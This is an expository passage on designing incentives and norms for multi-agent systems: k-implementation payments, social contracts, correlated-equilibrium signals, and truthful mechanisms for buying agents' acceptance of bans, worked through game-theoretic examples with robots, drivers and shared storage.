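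Finding the best roads to close is hard. Oesterle and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a result within a factor smaller than n/2 of the best in networks of n junctions. The best closure may also change with demand. In one of their networks, closing one road cuts travel time from 17 to 15 when most drivers are making one journey. When most are making another, closing that road alone raises travel time from 25 to 26, but closing a second road as well reduces it to 24.

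A permanent closure cannot suit both patterns of traffic, so later work has looked at restrictions that change while the agents act. Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, studies such restrictions as a way to achieve a system-wide goal. Oesterle and Grams have also extended PettingZoo, a toolkit for training several learning agents together, so that a governing program can restrict the agents' actions. A designer who uses changing restrictions does not fix every ban in advance. If the designer publishes a rule that ties each closure to observed traffic, that rule is still a social law, and drivers can take it into account when they plan.

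## What can a designer do when no permitted law is enough?

Sometimes no permitted law achieves the designer's goal. At the doorway, for instance, he may want both robots to slow down but have no authority over either firm. He can then offer the robots money, send them signals that help them coordinate, or pay them to accept a ban he could not impose.

### Promising to pay

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first version presented at a conference in 2003) considers a designer who can neither forbid an action nor fine anyone. His only power is that the agents believe his promises. He can promise each agent a payment that depends on what all of them do, so he must be able to observe their actions.

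Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that no agent uses a dominated strategy, not that the agents play an equilibrium. A strategy is dominated if the agent has another that is never worse and sometimes better. The designer therefore tries to make each agent's target action dominant, meaning that it dominates all the agent's other actions.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and a provider serves each agent at half speed if both choose it.

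| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The designer wants the two agents to choose different providers. He promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 chooses the fast one and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses the slow one. Agent 2 does better with the slow provider, getting 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 chooses the fast one and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 chooses the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the designer pays nothing because neither promise's condition is met.

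The lowest price of securing an outcome z is the sum, over all agents, of the most each could gain by deviating from it alone:

k(z) = Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>a</sub> [u<sub>i</sub>(a, z<sub>−i</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(z)]

Here z<sub>−i</sub> stands for the other agents' target actions, and a ranges over all of agent i's actions, including its target action, so no term is negative. When the others play their target actions, the designer must pay agent i the difference in payoff between its best action and its target action. He may have to promise more for cases in which another agent departs from the target, but those cases never arise. An outcome therefore costs nothing to secure exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium.

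Getting both robots to slow down at the doorway costs 2, because each could gain 1 by pushing on. In the dock game, it costs only 1 to get the outcome with a total of 5, where A uses the dock and B waits. A needs no payment to use the dock, and the designer promises B 1 for waiting if A uses it and 4 for waiting if A waits too. B ends up with 1, the same as if the designer did nothing, whereas a ban on B alone would leave it with 0. Getting both robots to wait would cost 6, since each could gain 3 by using the dock. That is more than the 4 they earn by waiting, and a common ban produces the same outcome for free.

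A promise can also settle which equilibrium the agents play, even when the designer has no authority over them. In the stag hunt, the designer can promise to pay 2 to any hunter who goes after the stag alone. Hunting the stag then brings 2 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting hares brings 1. Both hunters therefore go after the stag, and the designer pays nothing because neither hunts it alone.

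The designer still needs the money, because the hunters will not believe a promise he could not keep, and he has to pay if one of them oversleeps. Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that system failures could force him to pay, and that agents might collude to collect the payments. With the two providers, both agents could choose the fast one and share the promised 10, for a total of 16 instead of 10. Promising only 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 avoids this. These amounts are enough to make the target actions dominant, and the agents could get a total of at most 8 by colluding.

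Private information is harder to deal with. In another of their examples, an agent should take one action in the first situation and a different action in the second, but only the agent knows which situation it is in. For one choice by the other agent, the first action is worth 7 less than the second in the first situation, and 1 more in the second situation. No payments, however large, can make the agent act correctly in both, because the bonus for the first action would have to exceed the bonus for the second by at least 7 and also fall short of it by at least 1.

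*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the method to self-driving taxis and public transport. The method is attractive there because the designer can predict what the operators will do without computing an equilibrium. The application again assumes that the operators trust the designer to make the promised payments.

### Letting the agents fund the payments

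Rewards paid by an outsider can be expensive. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, propose a scheme of rewards and punishments that costs no more than the game produces and that every agent prefers to the original game. They prove that such a scheme can achieve the highest total payoff in any game, provided payoffs can be transferred like money and everyone can predict how the agents will play. The best outcome yields more in total than the agents would otherwise get, so each can receive what it would have had plus a share of the surplus.

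At the dock, suppose A must pay B 2.5 whenever A uses the dock and B waits. Using the dock is still better for A, which gets 2.5 instead of 2 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B expects this and waits, because it gets 2.5 by waiting and 1 by using the dock. Each robot gets 2.5 instead of the 1 it would get without the scheme, so both have reason to sign up. But somebody has to make A pay after it uses the dock, and Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer can't do that.

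The result depends on the goal being to maximize the agents' total payoff. Davoust and Rovatsos show that, for any significantly different goal, some games allow no scheme that does appreciably better than selfish play.

*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar limit for taxes and subsidies that sum to zero and leave no agent worse off. Such transfers only move money between agents, so the agents' total payoff must be at least as high as before. A designer who cares more about one agent than the others may prefer an outcome with a lower total, but then cannot compensate everyone. In some of the paper's numerical examples, giving one agent priority makes it impossible for any agent to gain. This happens when the best outcome the designer can still reach has the same total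 as the original one, so one agent could gain only if another lost.

### Private signals

A designer without money may still be able to help agents coordinate. In the game of chicken, two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge.

| | B yields | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver yields two times in three and averages 4⅔. Suppose an adviser picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with equal probability, and tells each driver only its own part. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other has heard "yield", so driving on brings 7 and yielding would bring 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or drive on, so yielding brings 4 on average and driving on would bring 3.5. Neither gains by disobeying, and each averages 5.

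A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a probability distribution over outcomes such that no agent gains by ignoring its recommended action while the others follow theirs. The adviser can do better still by telling both drivers to yield in half of cases and giving each driver the bridge in a quarter of cases. A driver told to yield is then indifferent between obeying and driving on, so the adviser cannot make both yield more often.

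| Arrangement | Average payoff per driver |
|---|---|
| A light that both can see gives the bridge to either driver with equal probability | 4.5 |
| Mixed equilibrium, without a signal | 4⅔ |
| Private signals, three outcomes equally likely | 5 |
| Best private signals | 5.25 |
| A law that forbids both to drive on | 6 |

The signals have to be private because a driver who knew that both had heard "yield" would drive on and get 7. A law against driving on does better than any signal here, but the designer needs authority over both drivers to impose it.

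Sun and Robaldo turn such signals into norms in *Norm Creation in Proposition Control Games*. In their version of chicken, two drivers get 4 each if both yield and 0 each if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A random number generator shows each driver a red or green light that the other cannot see, and the norm obliges drivers to yield on red and go on green. The lights are equally likely to be red for both drivers, green for only the first, or green for only the second. Each driver averages 3⅓, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

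The designer can choose the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the highest payoff for the worst-off agent, or the highest product of payoffs. He can also find each agent's best correlated equilibrium and average these equilibria. The resulting norm may not involve chance. In another of Sun and Robaldo's examples, an ambulance meets a bus at a crossroads, and always requiring the bus to stop gives the highest total payoff. The bus would rather go first, but it obeys because a crash would be worse than stopping.

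Sun and Robaldo show that a designer can find such norms in polynomial time, whereas finding a social law is often NP-complete. This advantage is limited because their method solves a linear program with one unknown for each cell of the payoff table, and the table is huge when there are many agents.

They also conclude that all rational agents will comply. This is true of an agent that expects the others to comply, but if A believes that B always drives on, whatever the lights show, A should yield even when its own light is green. Monderer and Tennenholtz remove the need for this expectation by combining signals with promises of payment. In the first version of chicken, the adviser could promise to pay a driver 15 for following its advice when the other driver does not. Following the advice is then best whatever the other driver does, and the adviser pays nothing if both follow it. Monderer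 and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can secure any correlated equilibrium in this way at no cost.

The drivers must still trust the adviser to use the odds he has announced. If he secretly favoured B, he would tell A to yield more often than those odds imply, but A would need many crossings to distinguish this from bad luck.

### A signal with a law behind it

No signal can help by itself at the dock, because a robot advised to wait would still do better by using it.

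A law can make the signal binding. Suppose a public coin toss picks one of the two robots, and the law forbids that robot to use the dock. The other robot uses it and gets 5, while the forbidden robot gets 0. Before the toss, each robot's expected payoff is 2.5, more than the 2 it would get if the law banned both. The law favours neither robot before the toss, although it restricts only one afterwards. Alternating by date gives the same average if the robots meet repeatedly, but the coin toss works even if they meet only once.

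The designer needs authority over both robots, and needs a coin that neither firm can rig. The ban on both is still the better law if every robot must get at least 2 on every visit. Maximin robots would also prefer the ban, because their worst case under the coin toss is 0.

### Paying agents to accept a law

A designer who cannot impose a ban may be able to pay the agent to accept it. But only the agent knows how much it would lose under a ban, and an agent that expects compensation has reason to exaggerate the loss. In 2022, Wu, Cao and colleagues published a mechanism for choosing a law in this situation, based on the theory of optimal auctions. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang extend the approach to goals written in the logic ATL and to laws that may ban several of an agent's actions.

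The designer puts a value on each property he wants the system to have, and a law is worth the total value of the properties it secures. Each agent has a private cost per ban, so three bans cost it three times as much as one. The designer knows only how likely each possible cost is. He asks the agents to report their costs, then chooses a law and pays them. His profit is the value of the law minus the payments.

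In their example, two agents write data to a shared storage, and an error occurs if both write at once. Suppose first that the designer knows the costs, 10 per ban for agent 1 and 15 for agent 2, and pays exactly those amounts. Three of the eight laws they compare are as follows:

| Law | Cost | Value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other controls the storage | 25 | 90 | 65 |
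| The same, and an agent in control must write at once | 50 | 106 | 56 |

The strictest law has the highest value, partly because it ensures that each agent can always get control eventually. But the two bans it adds to the two-ban law cost 25 and raise the value by only 16, so the two-ban law is the most profitable of the eight.

When costs are private, the designer needs a truthful mechanism, in which each agent does best by reporting its real cost, whatever the others report. In an invented case with one agent, the first ban is worth 30 to the designer and a second is worth another 12. The agent's cost per ban is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The designer buys the first ban for 15 if the agent reports a cost of at most 15, and the second for 6 if it reports at most 6.

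An agent with a cost of 4 per ban sells both bans for 21 and gains 13. If it claimed a cost of 8, it would sell only one ban and gain 11. An agent with a cost of 10 per ban sells one and gains 5. If it claimed a cost of 5, it would sell both and gain only 1. The agent's report determines how many bans it sells but not the price of each, so lying can only make it miss a profitable sale or sell at a loss.

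The designer sets prices by treating a reported cost x as x + F(x)/f(x), where F(x) is the probability that the cost is at most x and f(x) is the probability density at x. Here the sum is 2x and the first ban is worth 30 to him, so he buys it if x is at most 15. He doesn't buy it from an agent with a cost of 18, because he would have to offer a higher price. At a price of 15 he buys the ban three times in four and makes 11.25 on average. At a price of 20 he would always buy it but make only 10.

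Wu and colleagues prove that their mechanism is truthful and that no agent loses by taking part and reporting its real cost. They also prove that, if x + F(x)/f(x) never falls as x rises, no other mechanism with voluntary participation and honest reporting in equilibrium gives the designer a higher expected profit. Finding the best law is NP-hard, so they translate the problem into an integer linear program, which standard software can often solve. The paper includes proofs and worked examples but no experiments, so it is unclear how large a system the mechanism could handle in practice.

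They call the method self-enforcing because agents take part voluntarily, but an agent may accept a law and then break it. The agent with a cost of 4 could take its 21, use both forbidden actions anyway and save another 8. The designer therefore has to withhold payment until he has checked that the agent complied, or have a contract that a court or computer system will enforce. Either way, he has to be able to detect violations.

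In the model, the cost of a ban also doesn't depend on what the law forbids to others. At the dock, however, a banned robot loses 1 if the other can still use the dock, whereas if the law bans both, each gains 1 compared with having no law. Before paying for the bans separately, a designer could offer the robots a law that takes effect only if both accept it, which they might do without payment.
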